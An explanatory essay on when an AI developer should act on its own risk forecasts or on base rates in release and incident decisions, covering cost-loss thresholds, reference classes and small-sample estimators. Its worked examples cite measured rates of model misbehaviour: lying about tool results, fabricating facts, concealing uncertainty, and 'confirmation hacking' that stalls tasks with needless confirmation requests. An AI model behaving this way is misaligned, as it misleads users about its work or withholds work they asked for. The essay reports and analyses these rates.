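# When to act on an AI developer's own risk forecasts instead of base rates, in release and incident decisions

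## What a base rate and a developer's forecast are

An AI developer needs to estimate how much harm to expect when it is about to release a new model or is responding to harm from one already in use. It can use a base rate, which is how often the harm occurred in comparable past cases, or a forecast, which is its own estimate of the risk from the particular model or incident, made before the outcome is known. The two numbers often differ, and whether a model is released can depend on which one the developer uses.

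OpenAI has published figures on a behaviour it calls lying about tools, in which a model misstates what a tool such as web search returned, or invents a result. Its GPT-5.2 Thinking model did this 65 times per 100,000 assistant turns (replies). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast 198 for the successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If 65 is right for the new model, it is no worse in this respect than one the public already uses. If 198 is right, it misleads people about its tools roughly three times as often, which over ten million turns means about 19,800 incidents instead of 6,500. The people deciding whether to release the model have to choose which number to act on.

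The rate after release turned out to be 207, so the forecast was nearly right. But a release meeting does not have that third number, and for several other behaviours in the same study the old rate was the better guide. (OpenAI's team also fixed this particular forecast after the launch, though before looking at the outcomes, so nobody could have used the exact figure on the day.)

### The terms

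A base rate is a count of incidents divided by an exposure, which is the amount of use over which they were counted. For misbehaviour in chat, the natural unit of exposure is the assistant turn; for a serious security breach, it might be the release. A developer can learn very little from a count without its exposure. For example, 650 incidents in a million turns would equal GPT-5.2's rate of lying about tools, while 650 in 100,000 turns would be ten times that rate.

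The reference class is the set of past cases that are counted. The simplest choice is the model that the new one replaces. The previous-rate baseline is the prediction that the new model will misbehave as often as its predecessor. A forecast uses information about the new model itself. OpenAI's method is to replay past conversations with the candidate model, the one being considered for release, and count the bad replies. An engineer's considered guess is also a forecast if someone writes it down in time.

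In a release decision, the developer chooses whether to release the candidate to everyone, release it to a few users first, or hold it back. In an incident decision, something has gone wrong or seems to have gone wrong with a model in use, and the developer chooses whether to watch it, restrict a feature, or withdraw the model. Both kinds of decision have a base rate and a forecast, but the base rates come from different reference classes. If 4 of the last 50 alerts of a certain kind proved serious (invented figures), the base rate for the next such alert is 8%, and the forecast is the on-duty team's estimate for that alert, based on its logs.

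Release and incident decisions both depend on expected loss, the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Vrieze (2016) gives an example in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of teaching slides. Getting wet causes 47 units of displeasure, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 15, and the chance of rain is 30%. The expected loss is 0.3 × 47 = 14.1 without the umbrella and 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 with it, so taking it is better even though the day will probably stay dry. Similarly, a developer may be right to act on a harm it thinks unlikely.

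### When the past is a good guide

Williams and colleagues measure error as a multiple, the larger of prediction and outcome divided by the smaller. By this measure, the previous-rate baseline's error equals the size of the change between the two models, so the baseline is wrong by 2× if the rate doubles and right if the rate stays the same. A forecast is therefore more accurate than the previous rate only when its error is smaller than the change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the same work, reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. A forecast with that error is less accurate than the previous rate when the true rate rises by less than half or falls by less than a third.

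Base rates are hard to beat when little has changed, because the old rate comes from real people using real tools. A forecast has to imitate those conditions, and any flaw in the imitation causes error even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one. For example, OpenAI's category "conceals uncertainty" covers replies that present shaky information as certain. Its rate barely changed, from 244.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 246.8 for GPT-5.4, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 339.0.

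Some behaviours have steadier rates than others. Across four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found unsafe replies about self-harm at 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7 per 100,000 turns, so predicting the previous model's rate would have worked well at every release. For hateful content, the rates were 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0, and the same prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of two each time. A developer who knew only the first rate would have had no reason to expect the rise to 38.0.

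A behaviour can also be too new to have a base rate. GPT-5.1, for example, began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A developer relying on its existing list of tracked behaviours would have had no base rate for it.

Changes in users and tools are harder to handle because they can make both estimates inaccurate. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal shifts in use as reasons why past conversations may not resemble future ones. This problem affects both a base rate from last winter's traffic and a forecast made by replaying that traffic with a new model. The forecast accounts for the change of model, but if the developer also gave the model access to users' bank accounts, for example, neither estimate would reflect that.

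OpenAI argues that the behaviours whose rates change a lot are the most important to predict correctly. That seems right, but a developer learns which behaviours those are only after release. Before release, it has the forecast, which may itself be in doubt, and reasons to suspect a change, such as a new training method, tool or group of users.

### The reference-class problem

So far the base rate has come from the single preceding model, but other reasonable choices give different numbers. Before GPT-5.4, the latest model's rate of hateful content was 17.8 per 100,000 turns, while the arithmetic mean for the last three models was 22.4. If the developer held any model it expected to exceed 20, a limit invented for this example, it would release GPT-5.4 based on the latest model's rate but hold it based on the three-model mean.

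There is a case for each reference class. GPT-5.2 is the closest relative of the new model and includes whatever fixes OpenAI made after GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's rate of 38.0 is evidence that this behaviour can jump from one release to the next, and a reference class of only GPT-5.2 excludes that evidence. Better counting would not settle which class to use, since the two figures could both be accurate for the cases they cover. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 39.0, well above both.

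Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but usually holds fewer cases, so its rate is less precise. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised a survey of base-rate research for paying too little attention to this trade-off. He also distinguished being permitted to adopt a known base rate as one's probability from being required to, and he allowed for probability judgments that are not a single number. For the developer here, that would mean presenting the range from 17.8 to 22.4 at the meeting and acknowledging that it includes the limit of 20.

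A reference class should also specify the time period and the product. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that, for the typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's period of use than between neighbouring models, though they warn that changes to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. A rate from a model's first month can therefore differ from the rate in its third. Their counts also exclude business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and conversations with attached files, so a company that applied those rates to a coding product would be using a reference class that contains no cases of the relevant kind.

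The choice of reference class can change a decision, so a developer does better to choose the class before computing the rate. Once it has seen the rates, it can too easily find good reasons for the class with the convenient number.

### Accurate, more accurate, or useful

People who praise or dismiss a forecast often have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether it was accurate, which means comparing it with what happened, or whether it was more accurate than the base rate, which means comparing the error of each. They may also be asking whether it would have changed the decision. That depends on the break-even rate, the number of incidents per 100,000 turns above which releasing the model has a worse expected outcome than holding it back. If the forecast and the base rate are on the same side of the break-even rate, they lead to the same decision, whichever is more accurate.

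The table applies the three questions to four behaviours from Williams and colleagues, chosen because the answers differ between them. Rates are per 100,000 turns, and the last three columns contain calculated values.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Error of old rate | Error of forecast | Break-even rates at which the decision differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
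| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.18× | 1.04× | 65.0 to 198.2 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.01× | 1.37× | 244.0 to 339.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.20× | 1.19× | 11.4 to 11.5 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.19× | 1.55× | 17.8 to 25.1 |

The violence forecast was accurate by most standards but added almost nothing, because the old rate was practically the same number. The hate forecast was about a third too low but still beat the old rate. With a break-even rate of 20, it would have led the developer to correctly hold the model, though with a break-even rate of 30 both estimates would have led the developer to release it. The concealed uncertainty forecast was off by a factor of 1.37, which might seem respectable without the old rate for comparison. But over nearly the whole range where using that forecast would have changed the decision, it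 would have made the decision worse.

For lying about tools, the developer in the release meeting needs to choose between 65 and 198 only if its break-even rate falls between them. With a break-even rate of 50, it would hold the release whichever number it used, and with a rate of 300, it would release.

It is easy to mistake a good answer to the accuracy question for an answer to the other two. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. Simply reusing last year's rates as the forecast would probably also give a high correlation, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare.

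### The same problem in psychology and weather forecasting

In the 1950s, clinics were giving patients long batteries of psychological tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955) wrote in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it makes possible more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that reports on tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

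*Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) gives an example of a valid test that makes more errors than relying on the base rate alone. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, the test identifies 85% of the psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and flags 135 of the 900 who are not, for 150 errors. A clinician who skipped the test and called nobody psychotic would make 100. By the same arithmetic, the test makes fewer errors than the base rate only when between 15% and 85% of patients are psychotic. Above 85%, calling everybody psychotic makes fewer errors than using the test.

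The same instrument can be worth using in one place and not in another because base rates differ. Vrieze gives figures for one scale of a widely used personality questionnaire. Where 45% of the people tested had the condition, the scale classified 82% of everyone tested correctly, compared with 55% for always predicting the more common outcome. Where 16% had it, the scale was right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for always predicting the more common outcome. A developer's forecasting method could likewise be more accurate than the base rate for behaviours that shift between models and less accurate for those that do not.

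These comparisons treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Meehl noted that when one error is worse, the formula has to include how many times worse it is. For AI releases, one error usually will be worse, so a forecast that makes more errors in total may still be the better one to act on if it avoids the worse kind.

Meteorologists include costs from the start when they compare a forecast with a base rate. Their base rate is climatology, the long-run frequency of an event such as frost in a given place and season. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, describes someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. With only climatology to go on, this person should pay for protection either every time or never, whichever is cheaper. The average expense is then the smaller of C and P × L, where P is the climatological probability. A forecast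 has value only if using it lowers that average expense.

How much a forecast can improve on the base rate depends on the user's costs and losses. Suppose that frost comes on 10% of nights and costs an unprotected grower 1,000 each time (all figures are invented). If protection costs 100 a night, always protecting and never protecting both cost an average of 100 a night, and a perfect forecast would cut that to 10. If protection costs 5, the grower can protect every night, and a perfect forecast would save 4.50 a night. If it costs 900, the grower never protects, and a perfect forecast would save 10 a night. In general, according to CAWCR, a forecast is most valuable when the ratio of cost to loss equals the climatological probability. For an AI developer, a better forecast is therefore most useful when the base rate is close to the break-even rate. The guide also warns that a threshold tuned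 on past forecasts can perform worse than expected if conditions have changed or the sample was small. A developer with only a few releases to learn from should expect both problems.

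## Setting the risk level at which to act

A developer can work out how probable a harm must be to justify protecting against it by comparing the estimated burden of protection with the estimated damage from the harm. It can and should do this before anyone produces a base rate or a forecast, because a team that sees the forecast first can choose a threshold to suit it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and fully prevents a loss L. In a release decision, protecting might mean holding the model back until engineers have fixed a fault. If the developer protects, it pays C whether or not the harm would have happened. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Protection is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when

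p > C/L.

The action threshold is C/L, where C is the loss from holding a model back and L is the loss from a serious incident. If C is 10 and L is 100 (invented figures), the developer should hold the model back whenever the chance of an incident is above 10%.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. It also lists ratios that other researchers estimated for real activities: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are well below one half, so protection is often worthwhile even against a harm that will probably not happen.

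For misbehaviour that happens many times a day, the decision depends on the expected number of incidents, so the threshold for acting is a break-even rate. Suppose that releasing a model with web search switched off costs $400,000 over ten million turns, and that each lie about a tool does $40 of harm (both dollar figures are invented). Switching search off is then worth the cost if it prevents more than 10,000 lies, or 100 per 100,000 turns.

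### When protection is only partial

Many protective measures remove only part of the loss. If a measure removes a fraction e, the developer that uses it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Without the measure it expects to lose pL. The measure pays when C is less than the difference, peL, so the threshold rises to

p > C/(eL).

With C at 10 and L at 100, a measure that removes half the loss is worth using only when the risk is above 20%, and one that removes less than a tenth of the loss is never worth using. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) gets the same result by splitting the loss into preventable and unpreventable parts. The user suffers the unpreventable part whether or not they act, so it does not affect the comparison.

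Holding back a new model often gives only partial protection, because people keep using the old one, which also misbehaves. If OpenAI's forecast for lying about tools is right, holding back GPT-5.4 lowers the rate from 198.2 to 65.0 per 100,000 turns, so e is about 0.67. Under the previous-rate baseline, both models have the same rate, so e is zero and holding the new one back for this behaviour is never worthwhile.

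The rate that the developer should compare with the break-even rate therefore depends on the measure. If the measure would remove the harm altogether, as switching off web search would, the developer can use the new model's whole rate. It can also do so if the release would reach people who would otherwise use no model. If the choice is between two models serving the same users, it should use the difference between their rates.

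### The same rule in odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a release rule that looks different. Let R be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from delaying a safe one. (Kaur calls this ratio L, which already stands for the loss here.) Under this rule, the developer should release the model only if the posterior odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/R. The posterior odds are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, both given the evidence.

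This agrees with the cost-loss rule when C and L are expressed as the costs of errors. An unnecessary delay costs C. A developer that fails to protect and then has an incident loses L but saves the C that protection would have cost, so its mistake costs L − C. R is therefore (L − C)/C, and the odds threshold is C/(L − C). Dividing the odds threshold by one plus itself converts it to a probability, which is again C/L.

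If C is 10 and L is 100, the two errors lead to losses of 10 and 90, so R is 9 and the threshold odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Using L/C for R would lower this threshold only slightly, to 9.1%. But if C is 40, the correct threshold is 40% and using L/C gives 28.6%, so a developer would hold back models with risks between those two figures when it should release them.

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay. That regulator should allow a release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. Kaur uses such thresholds to derive how much clean testing a developer needs. Because this rule uses the probability that the model is unsafe, whereas the cost-loss rule above uses the probability of an incident, a developer applying it should count all the harm it expects from an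 unsafe model while the model is in use. That may be more or less than the harm from one incident.

### When a forecast changes the decision

As with the break-even rates for GPT-5.4, a forecast leads to a different decision from the base rate only when the threshold lies between the two, however far apart they are. In an invented example with a base rate of 5% and a threshold of 60%, even a forecast of 50% would not change the decision.

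In the web search example, the break-even rate of 100 falls between the old rate and the forecast for lying about tools. The developer would have left search on if it had used the old rate and switched it off if it had used the forecast. Switching it off would have been the better choice, since the observed rate was 206.8.

Forecasts can also be lower than the base rate, in which case acting on them means removing protection. Williams and colleagues tracked how often models fabricate facts, defined as presenting something as true after indicating in their reasoning that it is not. GPT-5.2 did this 267.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 127.2. A developer with a break-even rate of 200 would have protected users based on the old rate but not the forecast. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3. At $40 an incident over ten million turns, releasing it without protection would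 have caused about $1.29 million of harm, which an $800,000 measure could have prevented.

The reassuring forecast was more accurate than the old rate for "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. The old rate was 45.0, the forecast 22.6 and the outcome 17.6. With a break-even rate of 30, a developer acting on the old rate would have added protection that was not worthwhile.

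### What a forecast is worth

A single decision can turn out well by luck, so forecasters judge a method by its average cost over many cases. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, measure value on a scale with two fixed points. A forecast scores 0 if it does no better than the base-rate policy of always or never protecting. It scores 1 if it does as well as perfect foresight, with which the user would protect only when the harm was really coming. The formula is

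relative value = (cost under base-rate policy − cost with forecast) / (cost under base-rate policy − cost with perfect foresight).

Suppose, using invented figures, a developer makes 100 releases, 5 of which would each cause a serious incident costing 100. Its forecasting team flags 8 releases as dangerous, including 3 of the 5 bad ones. Protecting a release costs 10 and always prevents the incident. The developer pays 80 to protect the flagged releases and loses 200 on the two incidents the team missed, a total of 280, or 2.8 per release. Without a forecast, its cheapest policy is never to protect, which costs 5 per release, compared with 10 for always protecting. With perfect foresight, it would protect only the 5 bad releases, at an average cost of 0.5 per release. The forecast therefore saves 2.2 per release out of a possible 4.5, a relative value of 0.49.

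The same forecast can be worthless to a developer with different costs. If protection costs 40, using the forecast costs 320 + 200 = 520, or 5.2 per release, while never protecting costs 5 per release. The table extends the calculation to lower protection costs.

| Cost of protection | Base-rate policy | Cost with base rate | Cost with forecast | Cost with perfect foresight | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
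| 1 | Always protect | 1.00 | 2.08 | 0.05 | −1.14 |
| 5 | Either | 5.00 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 10 | Never protect | 5.00 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 40 | Never protect | 5.00 | 5.20 | 2.00 | −0.07 |

A negative value means that the developer would do better to follow the base rate. Of the 8 flagged releases, 3 go wrong (37.5%), and of the 92 others, 2 go wrong (2.2%). The forecast therefore moves the probability of an incident from 5% up to 37.5% or down to 2.2%, and it can help only a developer whose threshold is between 2.2% and 37.5%. At a cost of 40 the threshold is 40%, so even a flagged release is not dangerous enough to hold. At a cost of 1 the threshold is 1%, so the developer should protect even the releases that the team did not flag.

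These values depend heavily on a few cases. If the team had caught two incidents instead of three, the relative value at a cost of 10 would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.27.

A developer can often get more useful forecasts from the same people by asking for probabilities instead of flags. Suppose the team had rated 3 of its 8 flagged releases at 67% and the other 5 at 20%, and these ratings were right, with 2 incidents among the 3 and 1 among the 5. A developer whose protection costs 40 could then hold only the 3 releases rated at 67%. It would pay 120 for protection and lose 300 on incidents, or 4.2 per release. Using probabilities would make the forecast better than the base rate, although it was worse when it consisted only of flags.

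Murphy (1977) showed in *The value of climatological, categorical and probabilistic forecasts in the cost-loss ratio situation* that probability forecasts are worth more than either base rates or yes-or-no forecasts at every ratio of cost to loss if they are reliable, meaning that events rated at 20% happen 20% of the time. Unreliable probability forecasts can be worth less than these alternatives at some ratios, but moderate unreliability seldom changed the ranking in the cases Murphy examined.

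A yes-or-no forecast may suit few users, as Richardson's weather data show. He evaluated five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. For users with a threshold of about 0.3, a single yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight. Users with thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it. A probability forecast from the same centre was better for all of them, as long as each acted at their own threshold.

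Forecasters can also correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, half of a set of weather simulations predict an event, but over a long period such events have followed such predictions only 40% of the time. The forecaster therefore reports a probability of 40% rather than 50%. An AI developer could correct its own forecasts in the same way if it had a record of enough past forecasts.

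### What to count as a cost

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of C and L. C should include everything that the developer and others give up by protecting. For a delayed release, this means lost revenue, engineers' time and the benefits users would have had from the new model during the delay. Some of these may be safety benefits. For example, holding GPT-5.4 back over its lies about tools would have left users with a predecessor that fabricated somewhat fewer facts but engaged in confirmation hacking more than twice as often. For a two-week delay, C should include only two weeks of benefits, because users still get the rest later.

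L should include harm to users, harm to third parties, and remediation, which covers investigating the incident, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Costs that the developer would pay whether or not it took protective action, such as the salaries of a permanent response team, belong in neither L nor the cost of protecting.

Harm to third parties is probably the easiest item to leave out, because the developer may never have to pay for it. Suppose a new coding agent might corrupt data on other companies' servers, and engineers could prevent this by delaying the release for two weeks. The amounts below are invented.

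| Item | Counts towards | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the delay | C | $250,000 |
| Benefits to users lost during the delay | C | $150,000 |
| Harm to the developer's own users | L | $1 million |
| Remediation | L | $1 million |
| Harm to other companies and their customers | L | $6 million |

If the developer counts all the harm, the threshold is $400,000 / $8 million, or 5%. If it leaves out the harm to outsiders, L falls to $2 million and the threshold rises to 20%. Suppose the base rate is 4% and the forecast is 10%. The 5% threshold lies between them, so the developer has to decide which to trust. Both are far below 20%, so a developer that left out the harm to outsiders would approve the release without seeing any reason to discuss the forecast.

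Omissions can also make a developer too cautious. If it counted all the harm but ignored the benefits users lose from the delay, C would be $250,000 and the threshold would fall to about 3%. The 4% base rate alone would then lead it to hold the model, although a 4% risk does not justify the delay when those lost benefits are counted.

### Losses that have no price

Palmer and Richardson say that anyone who wants to measure a forecast's value has to put a number on the loss, even if it includes human suffering. Some people object that no sum of money can stand for a death or a ruined reputation, and Zhu and colleagues concede that loss of life cannot be expressed in dollars.

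The costs need not be measured in money, however, because the rule uses only their ratio. Richardson describes a way to find the threshold without prices. The decision maker gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then compares the certain result of taking protection with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The action threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which the two options seem equally good. In a release meeting, someone could ask how many needless delays the company would accept to prevent one incident. If the answer is 19, at least 1 delay in 20 has to prevent an incident, so the threshold is 5%.

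This method also works for people who dislike large losses more than the average cost would justify. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, someone who cares only about average cost acts when the probability of the loss is above 10%. Someone more averse to the large loss might give paying for protection a utility of 0.97, and would then act above 3%.

A developer that refuses to put a value on preventing a death still implies one through its decisions. If it releases a model with a 2% chance of killing someone, to avoid a delay costing $1 million, it has acted as if preventing the death were worth less than $50 million. It seems better to discuss that figure than to leave it implicit. The objection still has some force, because the people answering the question in the meeting are usually not the people who would be harmed, and they may accept too few delays.

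### Catastrophic losses

If the loss L is large enough, the threshold C/L is close to zero, and the rule appears to forbid every release. In an invented example, a loss of $1 trillion and a delay costing $10 million give a threshold of 1 in 100,000. A few dozen releases without a catastrophe cannot show that the risk is below that level, and Kaur argues that no feasible set of test prompts can do so for sufficiently rare harms. The base rate and the forecast could then both be above the threshold, in which case the developer would hold the model back whichever it used.

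Part of the reply is that a large loss justifies only measures that reduce it. If the delay would remove just 1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. A delay that only postpones the catastrophe does even less. Delay can also create catastrophic risks, for example if the new model fixes a weakness that attackers could exploit in the old one. Those risks count towards C, so the decision then depends on the difference between two very small probabilities.

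That makes the rule less absurd but not very useful here, because a developer that cannot estimate either probability to within a factor of a hundred can get almost any answer from the calculation. For such harms, it is probably wiser to require certain safeguards for every release, whatever the latest estimate, and to use the cost-loss rule only for harms whose probabilities the developer can estimate.

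### Repeated false alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms, which may lead people to stop responding. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to the fable. Running up the hill takes six villagers an hour each, which costs $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. But as many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, and in the fable the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

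In Roulston and Smith's model, people act on a warning with probability q. If q is the same at every warning threshold, the best threshold is still C/L. If people respond less often when more warnings are false, a higher threshold can be better. The simplest version assumes that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that q equals the threshold, so people act on 30% of warnings when the threshold is 30%. The best threshold is then about 58% when protection costs very little relative to the loss. For the villagers, whose ratio is 0.1, it is about 59% instead of 10%.

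These results depend on an assumed response, and the authors say the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They also find that raising the threshold helps most when high-probability forecasts are fairly common and users are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a ratio of 0.01, it can then cut the average cost by more than half. When such forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant, the saving is under 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are almost never issued. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a more recent framework, includes a penalty for lost trust after repeated false alarms and also finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the penalties assumed.

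For an AI developer, the objection applies to warnings that someone else has to act on. Executives may overrule a safety team that advises against every second release, and engineers may learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong. If the company has instead agreed to hold any model above the threshold, the decision doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning, so there is no reason to raise the threshold.

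When people can ignore a warning, Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to report their honest probability and leave the decision to others. A forecaster who privately raises the warning threshold is making assumptions about users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. Roulston and Smith also suggest that people are more likely to comply if they understand why false alarms occur. A safety team whose company has set a threshold of 10% could tell the executives in advance that about nine in ten models with a risk just above the threshold would have caused no incident.

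## Estimating a base rate from few incidents

Once a developer has set its threshold, it needs a base rate to compare with that threshold. For common misbehaviour, it can simply divide incidents by exposure, but the most serious harms may have happened once or never. The procedure has six steps: define the event, choose the reference class, count the exposure, correct for missed reports, estimate the rate, and state an interval around it. An error in the first four steps can easily be larger than the uncertainty the interval expresses.

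### Events, exposure and missed reports

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest a standard form for the question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the event to count and the period. They ask, for example, in how many conversations per year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when US users seek its support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Here the exposure is the number of conversations in which users seek that support. A developer that divided the same events by all its conversations would get a far lower rate, which would fall further whenever people used the chatbot more for unrelated purposes, such as finding recipes.

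The count and the exposure also need the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

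The next step is to correct the count for incidents that nobody recorded. OpenAI counts misbehaviour with a grader, a model that labels bad replies. In an invented example, a grader flags 100 replies and people confirm 90 of them. A test on replies already known to be bad shows that the grader detects 80%. The best estimate is then 90 / 0.8, or about 113 incidents. Confirming the flags matters most for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly flags 1 good reply in 10,000 adds about 10 false incidents per 100,000 turns, twice GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe replies about self-harm.

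Dividing a count of zero by the detection rate still gives zero, so the developer can multiply the exposure by the detection rate instead. If the grader catches only half of all incidents, 100,000 turns with no detected incidents count as 50,000. Late reports need a similar correction. If 60% of incidents are usually reported within a month, six reports from last month suggest about ten incidents.

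### Estimators for small counts

The raw rate is K/N, where K is the number of incidents and N is the exposure. When K is zero, the raw rate and the expected loss calculated from it are both zero, however small N is.

The usual margin of error also fails when there have been no incidents. It is 1.96 times the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/N), where r is the raw rate. If r is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval has no width, which implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small test sets with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, has the same problem, because resampling a set with no incidents always gives no incidents. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no observations, *How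 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time.

For K incidents in N turns, the Jeffreys estimate of the rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1), which adds half an incident and half a clean turn to the data. It is the expected rate after updating the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption when nothing else is known about a proportion, on the observed count. Williams and colleagues apply it before computing multiplicative errors, which would be infinite if either rate were zero. It raised GPT-5.2's rate for extremist content from 0.8 to 0.9 per 100,000 turns and left the rates for more common behaviours almost unchanged.

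The exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the highest rate at which a count this low would have at least a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is p, the probability of no incidents in N turns is (1 − p)^N. When no incidents have occurred, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/N when N is large, a result known as the rule of three.

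The table compares the estimates for a sample of 100,000 turns. All the rates are calculated, per 100,000 turns.

| Incidents | Raw rate | Jeffreys estimate | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 65 | 65 | 65.5 | 79.9 |

If there have been no incidents, the raw rate is zero and a developer using it would expect no harm, whereas the Jeffreys estimate is still above zero. With 65 incidents, the choice between the two makes no practical difference.

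Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that usually comes closer to the stated confidence, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. The extra width is probably worth accepting for a safety guarantee, because Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as stated if the turns are independent and share one rate.

A developer can also reverse the calculation to find how many trials without a failure it needs to show that the failure rate is below a chosen level, p. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use the formula N = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), where N is the number of trials and c is the required confidence. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 failure-free trials to show that the rate is below 5%, about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%, and about 300,000 to show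 that it is below 1 per 100,000.

### Zero incidents in 100,000 turns

Suppose a developer has found no incidents of some kind in 100,000 turns and expects 300 million turns of use. The Jeffreys estimate of 0.5 incidents per 100,000 turns implies 1,500 incidents, and the upper bound of 3 per 100,000 implies 9,000.

For an expected-cost calculation, the developer should use the average of the plausible rates, 1,500, because expected cost is proportional to the rate. At $40 an incident, the invented figure from the web search example, the expected harm is $60,000, so a measure costing $100,000 is not worth buying. Using the upper bound would put the harm at $360,000 and make the measure seem well worth its price, but it would count the developer's caution twice, because the action threshold already reflects how much worse an incident is than needless protection.

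A developer giving a regulator a safety guarantee needs to use the upper bound of 9,000 incidents, because a guarantee of no more than 1,500 would have a substantial chance of being wrong. With the upper bound, it can say that if the true rate were any higher, a sample this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. If it gives such a bound for each of 20 behaviours, it should expect up to one of them to be wrong. To hold the chance of any error across all 20 to 5%, it can allow each bound a 0.25% chance of error, which doubles the bound for a clean sample to about 6 per 100,000.

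Both figures depend on the starting assumption. Another common one, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an estimate of (K + 1)/(N + 2), or 1 per 100,000 here. That would mean 3,000 incidents and an expected harm of $120,000, so the $100,000 measure would be worth buying after all. When the choice of assumption changes the decision, the developer needs a better reason for choosing one, or a method such as conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case among all the assumptions the developer considers reasonable.

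### One incident in five releases

Data are much scarcer for harms counted per release. If one of a developer's five releases led to a serious incident, the raw rate is 20% and the Jeffreys estimate is 25%. The exact 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from about 0.5% to 72%. This range includes almost any threshold the developer could plausibly have set.

A clean record is not much more informative. With no incidents in five releases, the exact upper bound is 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, but it is a poor approximation below about 30 cases.) The Jeffreys estimate is 8.3%, so a developer with a 5% threshold would hold back its next model despite having had no incidents. The estimate is that high mostly because the method adds half an incident. It would fall below 5% after ten clean releases, but the upper bound would not until after 59. Williams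 and colleagues studied four releases that came out over about seven months. At that pace, 59 releases would take roughly a decade.

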